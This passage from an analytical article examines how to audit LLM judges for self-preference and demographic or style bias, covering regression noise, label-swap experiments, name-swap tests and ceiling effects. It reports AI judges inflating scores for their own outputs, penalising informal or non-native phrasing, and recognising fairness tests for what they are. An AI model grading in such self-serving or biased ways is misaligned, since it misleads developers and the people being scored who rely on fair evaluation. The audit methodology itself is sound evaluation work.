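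Rater reliability determines how much higher a grader's correlation is with the average of two raters than with one. With a single-rater reliability of 0.745, a perfect grader would reach a correlation of 0.86 with one rater and 0.92 with the average of two. A third human rater as reliable as the first two would reach 0.745 and 0.80. Rangel and Davalos note that models trained on ASAP 2.0 reach a QWK of 0.78 to 0.80, above the human figure of 0.745. If the target is an average of two raters, those models are only about as good as another human rater.

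The raters also have to measure what the audit is about. As a quick check for studies that rank AI systems, Narayanan suggests calculating how much of the variation in human ratings lies between systems. In the SummEval data, the system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, depending on which quality they rated, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers agreed with each other, but mostly about which news articles had the better summaries, so their ratings could not have shown whether a judge ranked the systems correctly. A panel can pass this check and still be wrong, since raters could consistently prefer a system for a bad reason.

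Comparisons like these can measure severity and, with a second rater, separate compression from human noise. They can't test for favouritism, because they compare scores across levels of quality, not across groups of people. Neither of Sunkavalli's essay collections includes the writers' demographics.

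## Regression studies of judges that score their own outputs

Developers often have a language model grade answers written by itself or by another model from its family. Many researchers suspect such judges of self-preference, which means rating their own outputs above equally good outputs by other models. A judge that ranks its own answers first may just write the best answers, so auditors often control for human quality scores in a regression. Noise in those scores can create a false gap between the judge's own outputs and other models' outputs, as it can between the two groups of essay writers.

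### The regression in *Play Favorites*

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 question-answering and summarization prompts. There were three Claude models and two each from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Three trained human raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six dimensions, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text, and the average of the three served as the reference score. The nine models then scored the answers as judges. Leaving out a constant for each dimension, the regression for each judge is

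judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ × own output + λ × same family + error

"Own output" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Same family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. The self-preference estimate is γ, the extra credit a judge gives its own answers over answers from other families with the same human score. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, a judge that gives an answer from another family 0.4 will give its own answer 0.65 when both have a human score of 0.5. Each judge has its own constant and slope, which keeps general severity and compression out of the self-preference estimate.

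γ was positive for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for the two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so an effect that size could change which of them ranked higher. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected the judgments in November 2024, and newer models have since replaced all nine models. They also used 90% confidence intervals, so about one in ten judges with no self-preference would show a significant effect by chance.

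### How large a quality gap would produce the effect

Spiliopoulou and colleagues interpret a slope near one as strong alignment with the human scores. That would be right if the human scores had no noise, but the raters' average agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If alpha roughly equals the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of three gives

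3 × 0.28 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54

A judge with a true slope of one would therefore have a fitted slope of about 0.54. A fitted slope near one would suggest that the judge exaggerates differences in quality or shares the raters' errors.

By Goldberger's formula, the same noise adds (1 − reliability) × true slope × quality gap to γ. If the true slope is one and the judge has no favouritism, an estimate of 0.02 requires a quality gap of

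0.02 ÷ 0.46 = 0.043

If GPT-4o's answers were truly 0.043 better on average than those from other families, a fair GPT-4o judge would appear to favour itself by 0.02. Most of the models' average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a quality gap of 0.043 is almost half of that range. It is large, but possible for one of the best models when the comparison group includes the two weakest. A quality gap of 0.02 would produce a little under half of the apparent bias.

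This estimate is rough. If the judge compresses its scores and has a true slope of 0.5, the gap has to be twice as large. Agreement varied by dimension, from 0.14 for logical robustness to 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, and the required gap varies with it from about 0.03 to 0.07. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors average zero, which can't be true for answers that deserve the top mark.

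The reliability could also be lower than 0.54. A more expert team rated 210 of the answers, and its average ratings correlated at only 0.33 with those of the original raters. If the two teams' averages were equally reliable and their errors independent, the reliability would be 0.33, and a gap of 0.03 would be enough. All three original raters agreed on 81% of scores, and 91% of ratings fell within the range of the experts' ratings, but raters who give most answers a high mark will often agree even if they can't tell which answers are better.

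An auditor can estimate the true gap from the same data by taking the difference in average human score between GPT-4o and the other families, because random errors in the human scores mostly cancel over 596 prompts. Multiplying this difference by 0.46 gives the part of γ that noise would produce in a judge with a true slope of one.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated self-preference from a judge's scores. If the judge was fair and the estimate came from noise, this correction would wrongly lower its own model's scores by 0.02.

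### Which robustness checks address noise

Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among human raters can inflate their estimates if the ratings don't fully capture differences between models. They ran several checks, and the main results held up in all of them.

In the most relevant check, the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other language models. They removed one family's answers from the data, used the average score from that family's judges as the reference for the remaining answers, and repeated this for each family. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed self-preference. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on a peculiarity of the human raters, but it rules out noise only if the new reference is much more reliable than the human scores. Noise would add only 10% of the quality gap to γ if the new reference had a reliability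 of 0.9, but about 46%, as with the human scores, if its reliability were near 0.54.

Another check removed the answers of the two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The estimates fell slightly, and those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that a narrower range of quality leaves less scope for judges to treat their own outputs differently. Noise would also lower the estimates, because removing weak competitors reduces the judge's average lead over the rest. Suppose GPT-4o's answers are 0.043 better on average than those of the seven models from other families, and 0.08 better than those of the two weakest. Its lead over the remaining five is then 0.028, and the false estimate falls from 0.020 to 0.013. A slight fall is therefore some evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part.

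The remaining checks don't address noise in the reference, because they all still use the noisy human score as the predictor. Controlling for answer length tests whether the judges give longer answers higher scores, and it barely changed the estimates. Allowing a curved relationship between the two scores, or treating the judge's scores as ordered categories, tests the form of the model.

### Why the negative estimates matter

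By Goldberger's formula, noise lowers the estimate of γ when the judge's own answers are worse than the other models'. Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest models, so noise alone would make its estimate negative and those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet positive.

But noise can't easily explain Llama's largest negative estimate, which was on faithfulness, where the human raters saw very little difference between the models. If the quality gap is close to zero, noise adds almost nothing to γ, however unreliable the individual ratings are. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that the Llama judges are too critical of their own faithfulness. The human raters might also have consistently missed real faults in the Llama answers, since averaging doesn't remove errors that always go the same way.

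The family results also suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to the weaker models Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Noise would not have raised the estimate if those two models' answers were no better than the average answer from other families.

Negative estimates are common in newer work too. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found positive self-preference in eight, negative in nine and almost none in three. They asked each judge to choose between its own answer and another model's answer of similar quality, rather than using a regression. They compared how often it chose its own with how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. The difference ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

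Matching answers on a noisy score removes only part of the quality gap, as does controlling for the score. Yang and colleagues counted two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each score was the average of two other AI judges' scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.66. That implies a reliability of about 0.79 for the average, so about a fifth of the true gap between two models would remain among their matched answers. This could help explain why stronger models often showed more self-preference. It can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model that chose its own answers unusually rarely.

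### Using the human score as an outcome

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, define self-preference differently. Their regression treats the human scores and the judge's scores alike as outcomes and asks whether the difference between the two graders changes with the model that wrote the answer. For a simple rating scale, the estimate is

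(judge's average for its own answers − judge's average for others) − (human average for the judge's answers − human average for others)

Noise in the human scores cancels in these averages, so it doesn't create a false gap. But compression can create one, because the judge's slope is no longer estimated from the human scores. If the judge's true favouritism is f and its true slope is b, the estimate is f + (b − 1) × quality gap.

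Suppose the stronger group's essays in the running example are the judge's own, and average 70 against 60 for the rest. The original judge has a slope of one, and this method correctly finds no favouritism. If a developer then moves all the judge's scores a third of the way towards 65, the judge still treats equally good essays alike, but the method gives −3.3 points, which wrongly suggests that the judge marks its own essays down. Direct regression on the human marks gives +2.2 points for the same scores. An auditor who gets opposite signs from the two methods therefore can't conclude that the judge is biased for or against its own essays.

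Chen et al. (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use a simpler measure, which is the judge's score for its own answer minus a gold judgment that stands in for true quality. On a rating scale, this difference would also include the judge's general severity, since a judge that is lenient with everyone would be lenient with itself.

### Comparing judges on the same answers

An auditor with several judges can do without human scores by checking whether a judge rates its own model's answers higher than other judges do. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so any answers from its family came from other models.

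Awuni and colleagues first calculated how much more often each judge chose its own family's answers than other families'. Self-preference by this measure was 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, but the measure correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers. When they instead compared each judge with the other judges of the same answers, the estimates were 0.076 for both Qwen and Yi, and positive for all four families.

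They also added human verdicts to a regression as a check on quality, and the same-family coefficient rose only from 0.370 to 0.382. The verdicts were noisy, with only moderate agreement between the two annotators. But even perfect verdicts should have changed the coefficient little, because one judge from the same family and three from other families assess every answer, so the design already balances quality.

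Differences in accuracy between judges can still imitate favouritism. A judge that guesses will choose every family's answers half the time, so a weak writer that is also a poor judge will seem to favour itself. This could explain Yi's result. The other judges chose Yi's answers 42% of the time and the Yi judge chose them 50% of the time, counting ties as half. It can't explain Gemma's result, because Gemma's share crossed 50%, from 46% with the other judges to 54% with the Gemma judge. Poor accuracy can move a share towards 50%, and high accuracy can move it further away on the same side, but neither can move it across. The Gemma judge must have rewarded something in Gemma's answers that the other judges didn't.

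Familiarity is one possible explanation for the same-family effect. Each token of same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judges as each token of text from other families, and controlling for predictability reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%.

An inaccurate judge can also affect a regression that pools many judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 and then rate each other's choices on a 7-point scale. They estimated a self-preference of 0.18 points, using a regression that controlled for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's choices. The estimate fell to 0.003 after they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

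Neither of those judges rated its own choices much differently from other models' choices. But if the other judges rated these two judges' choices poorly, the regression would have predicted low scores from these two as well, and their usual high scores would have been measured as self-preference. Giving each judge its own slope, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, would reduce this problem. Although the average was near zero, some judges rated their own choices well above or below what the regression predicted. The judges saw only lists of prewritten elements, so the study can't detect a preference for a model's own writing style.

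Judges also make more mistakes on answers that are hard to grade, which may include many of their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers by how accurately 12 judges had graded them. Of the four best models on a coding benchmark, three still made more errors in their own favour at each level of difficulty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead compares a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for another model's wrong answers.

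### Three measures that disagree about the same judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. The same models then judged the answers without being told which model wrote each one. For each question, a judge scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them from best to worst.

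Ansari and colleagues calculated three measures of self-preference. The rank difference is how many places higher a judge ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did. The score difference is how many more points it gave that answer than they did. The win rate is the share of competing answers that it ranked below its own. The table's two columns of average ranks are derived from the study's published averages, and rank 1 is best.

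| Judge | Rank from other judges | Rank from itself | Rank difference | Score difference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Terra is biased against its own answers when measured by score difference, but it strongly favours them by the other two measures. Qwen has one of the largest score differences of the eight judges but loses most of its comparisons. The measures give different results because each also reflects something other than self-preference.

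The score difference partly reflects how severe a judge is overall. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, so it probably scored most other answers even lower. Answer quality also affects the win rate. Opus almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also ranked Opus's answers near the top. Qwen's answers were among the weakest, so even generous scoring left them near the bottom.

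The rank difference avoids both problems, and Ansari and colleagues use it as their main measure. All eight judges had a positive rank difference, averaging 1.22 places. But the ends of the ranking limit how large the difference can be. The other judges ranked Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could raise them by only about one place, and it did so almost every time. Its rank difference is therefore close to the largest it could get, although it is only a third of Sol's.

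The rank difference also depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average, which would look like self-preference if its answers were weak. This might explain Qwen's result on the clinical questions, but a second test makes that less likely. The same models held 200 simulated consultations with patients, and the judges ranked the transcripts at several lengths. Qwen's consultations were the best overall after two turns and the worst after eight. Qwen ranked its own higher than the other judges did at both lengths, at about 2.9 against 3.5 after two turns and 5.9 against 6.3 after eight. Random ranking would have placed its two-turn consultations lower than the other judges did.

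Sol's result is the hardest to explain by accuracy. The other judges ranked its answers slightly below the middle, while Sol ranked them near the top. As with Gemma, a difference in accuracy alone can't explain the change in rank. The result also doesn't depend on Sol being told which answers were its own. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the models' names, the average rank difference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15.

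Sol could still be right about its answers if it detects clinical merit that the other judges miss. Ansari and colleagues published the study before finishing their blinded physician review. That review could be informative even if individual physicians are unreliable, as long as the researchers compare average ranks instead of using each physician's rating as a control. Random errors would pull the physicians' average rank for Sol's answers towards 4.5, but wouldn't make answers that deserve an average rank of 1.7 look slightly worse than average.

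## Experiments that change or match one feature of the output

An audit that compares a judge's scores with human marks has to allow for noise in those marks. An experiment can avoid this by having the judge score the same text twice with only one thing changed, such as the applicant's name or the author label. If the judge adds f points because of a label, the two scores are

score with label = a + b × Q + f + error

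score without label = a + b × Q + another error

Subtracting the second score from the first leaves f plus the difference between two errors that average zero. True quality cancels, so the experiment needs no human marks, and there is no quality gap to produce the false favouritism described by Goldberger's formula. If the errors were independent and as large as those in the running example (about 7 points), 400 essays would be enough to estimate f to within about one point. Fewer may be enough with real judges, because some of a judge's error comes from the text, is the same both times, and so cancels.

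Compression can still change the size of the effect. A judge that moves every score a third of the way towards the average turns a three-point bonus into a two-point one. The result also applies only to the feature the experiment changed, so a judge that ignores names could still mark down a dialect that is more common in one group.

### Telling a judge that it wrote the text

Chae and colleagues ran a label experiment after their blind test showed almost no average self-preference. The same ten judges scored 800 sets of story elements, half chosen by the judge itself and half by other models. Each judge scored each of its sets twice, once labeled as the judge's own and once labeled as another language model's.

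Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, compared with labeling it as another model's. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and the effect was almost the same whether the label was true or false. Because the sets were identical under both labels, neither their quality nor noise in a reference score can explain the difference.

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and overall scores by 0.20 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it doesn't simply make judges more generous.

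These results are most relevant to systems that tell a model it is reviewing its own work. They don't imply that judges favour their own answers in blind tests, or that every kind of label has this effect. In the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, showing judges the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. Those judges saw only names, whereas Chae and colleagues explicitly labelled the work as the judge's own.

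### Own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers

To test whether a judge favours its own writing when it isn't told who wrote each text, researchers have to compare different texts, because they can't change a text's real author while keeping its words the same. They can still match the texts on quality.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues compared a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for another model's wrong answers. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the reference, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for that one. The difference between the two probabilities is the extra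 support the judge gives its own wrong answers. They showed each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

The comparison separates bias from guessing, because a judge that guesses will vote for anyone's wrong answer half the time.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to the methods of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the judges' support for other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods measured. In 44% of the experiments, no bias remained or the bias was negative, and in 50% the result lost statistical significance.

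The table gives some of the results as average probabilities, with the middle column calculated by subtraction. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, AlpacaEval tests how well models follow instructions, and XSum contains news articles to summarize.

| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
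| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, coding | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The 89.6% reduction is large partly because the original measure was poor. That measure counted every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference, so a judge that guessed would have scored 50%, and the comparison would remove all of it. Opposite biases can also cancel in the average, because a judge that prefers other models' wrong answers counts as a reduction of more than 100%. The differences in the table are more informative, and some of them are large.

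The remaining bias was concentrated in particular models and tasks. On MMLU, all five Qwen2.5 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, and the bias grew with model size, from 2.8 to 19.3 percentage points. All three judges tested on truthfulness still had a bias of 9 to 12 points. On maths problems, the bias fell by an average of 99%, but those results are imprecise because the stronger judges got few problems wrong. Qwen2.5 72B still had a bias of 20 points, based on only 20 problems.

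### What a right/wrong label leaves uncontrolled

Two wrong answers can differ widely in quality. Suppose the true quality of two models' essays is normally distributed, with means of 70 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10 for both, and any essay below 65 counts as a failure. The first model's failed essays then average 58.6 and the second's 54.9, so matching on failure removes only about two-thirds of the ten-point gap, even if the label has no errors. If the first model judged both sets fairly, it would score its own failures 3.7 points higher on average, and an auditor could mistake this for self-preference.

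This could help explain why the bias was larger for the bigger Qwen models, whose wrong answers may be closer to correct or better argued. But Roytburg and colleagues found that their comparison models were, on average, about as accurate as the judge. Restricting the comparison to models of similar accuracy gave consistent but less precise results.

A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer because it agrees with that answer, even if it doesn't recognize it as its own. If the judge misunderstands a question, it will probably write a wrong answer and then approve of it, while rejecting a different wrong answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were again consistent but less precise, so agreement with the answer probably isn't the whole explanation.

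The labels are less reliable on the open-ended tasks (AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness), where a majority vote of three other AI models decided which answer was better. The panel probably rejected some answers that were better than the reference, and this would happen more often with a strong judge's answers than with a weak model's. But label errors can't explain the bias on MMLU, which has an answer key.

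### Self-preference on objective coding tests

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* seems to contradict these results. Pombal, Rei and Martins asked judges whether programs would pass specific tests, then ran the tests to get the right answers. For failed tests, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed programs by unrelated models, so a ratio of one means no self-preference. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B.

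When the researchers grouped the programs by how hard they were to grade, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with usable figures. Claude Sonnet's ranged from 1.3 to 2.8. GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 among the hardest programs, a result consistent with no self-preference, so difficulty explains at least part of its overall ratio.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because one figure is a percentage reduction and the other is a ratio. In the coding row of the table above, the comparison removed 60% of Qwen2.5 72B's measured self-preference, but the judge was still 1.7 times as likely to vote for its own wrong program as for another model's, close to Claude Sonnet's ratio. Both studies also find that some judges show little or no self-preference.

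GPT-5's ratio is much larger than Roytburg and colleagues' results would imply. GPT-5 is newer than any model they tested, and its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A judge that rarely makes mistakes about other models' programs can have a very high ratio even if it makes only a modest number of mistakes about its own. Pombal and colleagues also didn't match programs on the mistake they contained. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing a program, it may have misread it again when grading, and grouping programs by difficulty wouldn't remove that effect.

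On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with subjective criteria, each judge's scores were adjusted for its general leniency and then compared with the majority verdict of five AI judges. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. Compression could account for much of Gemma's figure. Gemma also scored GPT-5's answers 12.5 points too low, and both errors would be expected if Gemma had trouble telling good answers from bad ones and its own were among the weakest.

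### Changing the name on an application

Swapping names is the standard experimental test for demographic favouritism. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used 12 fictitious applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave each application 40 different names in turn, chosen to suggest a race and gender, and had five models rate the resulting applications from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four.

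In the rating and accept-or-reject tests, every name appeared on every application, so the groups couldn't differ in quality. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the same applications scored 0.047 points higher with Black names than with White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), so a small effect favoring Black names is possible.

One apparent sign of discrimination in the study disappeared when Vohra and Ravikiran accounted for differences between the applications. They had repeated the hiring test on a smaller set of pairings, with two rewordings of the instructions. Under one rewording, Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points. But the pairing schedule had accidentally matched Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those paired with White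 names. When the researchers compared how ratings of shared applications changed with the wording, the effect fell to −0.01. A new set of pairings, balanced within each application, gave +0.01.

This false effect came from the difference in quality that the faulty schedule created, not from noisy human marks. The researchers could find the mistake because they had ratings of the same applications under the original wording. An auditor of real applications usually doesn't know how each one would have scored under a different name.

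A null result also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. With additional data, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places in the hiring rankings. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out penalties of the size that an earlier study of charitable aid reported for Asian names.

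Judges may also notice what an experiment is testing. When the models ranked four copies of one application under different names, they ranked all four as tied every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also tied every group of applications that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. But a comparison that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference either. The ranking results therefore come from groups in which the applications also differed in quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality.

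### Changing the style but not the content

Unlike swapping a name, changing the style of a text means rewriting it, which can also change its quality. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 maths, programming and essay questions. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models graded all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar and style.

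Informal language lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average essay score by 1.90 points and Qwen 2.5 72B's by 1.20. Non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90 points, and grammatical errors by 0.60 and 0.30. The models had instructions to ignore style, so these penalties are real faults if the rewritten essays made the same arguments equally well. The human scores can't confirm that, because the researchers assigned one score to each question, not to each version of the essay. This is less of a concern for the grammatical errors, which are less likely to weaken an argument than a complete change of register.

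Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, changed the text less. They used 3,822 model-written responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. Four judges decided whether each response pointed to one of the two people (biased) or to neither (neutral). The researchers then added typing errors and compared each judge's verdicts with its verdicts on the clean text.

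When about 30% of words contained errors, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and two from biased to neutral. The figures were 112 and 20 for Qwen3 8B, 31 and 9 for Gemma 4 12B, and 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4.

Some of this imbalance would arise even if the typing errors only made judges guess. A guess is twice as likely to name one of the two people as to name neither, and most judges started with slightly more neutral verdicts than biased ones. For the three smaller models, random guessing on some of the responses would change about 2.5 verdicts from neutral to biased for every one it changed from biased to neutral. That ratio is enough to explain Gemma's result, but not Qwen's, and certainly not Llama's.

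With the errors added, the share of responses that Llama labelled biased rose from about 45% to 51%, although the researchers had designed the errors to leave the meaning unchanged. An auditor who used this judge to compare carefully edited posts with hastily typed ones could find more prejudice in the hastily typed posts even if both sets were equally prejudiced.

Ryu and colleagues note that their test measures whether verdicts are stable, not whether they are correct. They didn't have people check that the text kept its meaning, and they didn't check whether judges picked the person the stereotype would suggest. The much smaller effect on GPT-5.4 suggests that the text usually remained understandable, so most of Llama's changes in verdict were probably mistakes.

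### How a ceiling distorts an experiment

Experiments remove the problem of noisy human marks, but a scale with a fixed top can still distort the result. Suppose a judge adds one point to any work labelled as its own, whatever the work's quality. Before adding the bonus, the judge is equally likely to give each work the score it deserves, one point less, or one point more. The scale ends at 10, so any higher score becomes a 10.

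| Deserved score | Average without the label | Average with the label | Apparent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 9.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9.67 | 10.00 | 0.33 |

The bonus is the same for every work, but it appears three times as large for a work that deserves a 7 as for one that deserves a 10. If one model's answers deserve 7s and another's deserve 10s, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the judge is more biased when it grades the first model's answers.

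This comparison of two changes is called difference-in-differences. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, raises a more general objection to using it on rating scales. Most versions of the method assume effects add up in equal steps, but the difference between two ordered categories isn't well defined. Moving an essay from 6 to 7 may take a smaller improvement than moving it from 9 to 10. Equal changes in perceived quality could then produce unequal changes in score even if no score reached the ceiling.

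Many judges score close to the ceiling. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), a judge rated summaries by five models on three public benchmarks. The average score for avoiding invented content was at least 9.972 out of 10 for every model on every benchmark, so no label could have raised it noticeably. How much room scores have to rise also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same solutions to research-level maths problems. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the 10-point scale, while two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. If a label made all four models more generous by the same amount, the effect would look smaller for the Qwen3 models.

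A ceiling can also hide a penalty. If a judge rates an answer well above the threshold for a 10, a penalty can lower that rating without changing the score. Jadhav and colleagues found almost no style penalties in maths and concluded that bias increases with the subjectivity of the task. But both models gave near-perfect scores to most maths answers, and these scores were uncorrelated with human scores that ranged from 7 to 10. The absence of a penalty in maths is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The programming result is more convincing because the models' scores there correlated with the human scores at about 0.48, so they did respond to differences between answers.

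The ceiling may also have affected whether judges in the label experiment appeared to raise scores for their own work or lower them for other models' work. Chae and colleagues tested this by comparing the labelled scores with earlier blind scores. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for other models' work. GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest blind scores and raised their scores least under the "own" label. Mistral's blind scores averaged about 6 out of 7, which left little room to rise. GPT-5.5's averaged about 5, so a ceiling is a less convincing explanation for its result. The main result is safer because a ceiling would shrink the 0.43-point difference between the two labels, not create it.

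Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether a ceiling could explain their results. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score. The researchers chose that score at random, so it contained no information about the text. The note lowered the average score for all eight models, by up to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, though the fall for Llama 3.1 8B was too small to distinguish from zero.

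A ceiling could produce such a fall even if the note only made the scores more erratic, because a text that normally gets a 5 can only lose points. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and text whose average score without the note was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, by an average of 0.23 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34). That is close to the average fall of 0.25 across all 160 combinations, so the ceiling can't be the main cause.

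The ceiling may still have contributed. Scores fell more for texts closer to it, but after the researchers adjusted for model and type of task, their estimate of this relationship was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study's closer look at GPT-4.1 is less informative on this point because it used a story whose score without the note was exactly 5.00 and so could only go down.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran a test without numerical scores. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three compliance categories, with human labels as the correct answers. Adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A ceiling can't explain this drop, because the categories have no maximum score.

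## Risk scores and reward models checked against outcomes and preferences

Audits of risk scores usually put the score on the horizontal axis and the later outcome on the vertical axis, which makes them reverse regressions. This is because a hospital can observe which patients later fall ill but can't rerun a patient's year with one detail changed.

Noise in the outcome that is unrelated to the score doesn't flatten this line, because the slope depends on the variance of the predictor, not that of the outcome. In the running example, regressing the human mark on the original judge's score gives a slope of 0.67 whether the variance of the human's error is 0.5 or 5. The extra noise only scatters the points more widely, so the auditor needs more cases to estimate the slope as precisely.

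A slope below one in this direction is therefore evidence that the scores really are too extreme. They would still appear too extreme if the outcome were measured perfectly.

Wrongly recorded yes-or-no outcomes are the exception. Chance determines whether a patient with a 30% risk falls ill, and this doesn't lower the slope, but recording errors do. Suppose a hospital's records list 10% of ill patients as healthy and 10% of healthy patients as ill. The recorded rate of illness is then 0.1 + 0.8 × the true rate, so even a perfect risk score has a slope of 0.8. Like a pass/fail judge's mistakes, these errors can't average zero, because an ill patient can only be misrecorded as healthy and a healthy patient only as ill.

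### The calibration slope in clinical prediction

For yes-or-no outcomes, clinical researchers fit the line to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and probabilities of 90% and 10% have log-odds of 2.20 and −2.20. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* gives the equation, which in words is

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × predicted log-odds

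The calibration slope is β. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% fall ill 75% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 10% fall ill 25% of the time. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting surgical risk, calls such predictions too extreme. They can still be reliable for patients at medium risk.

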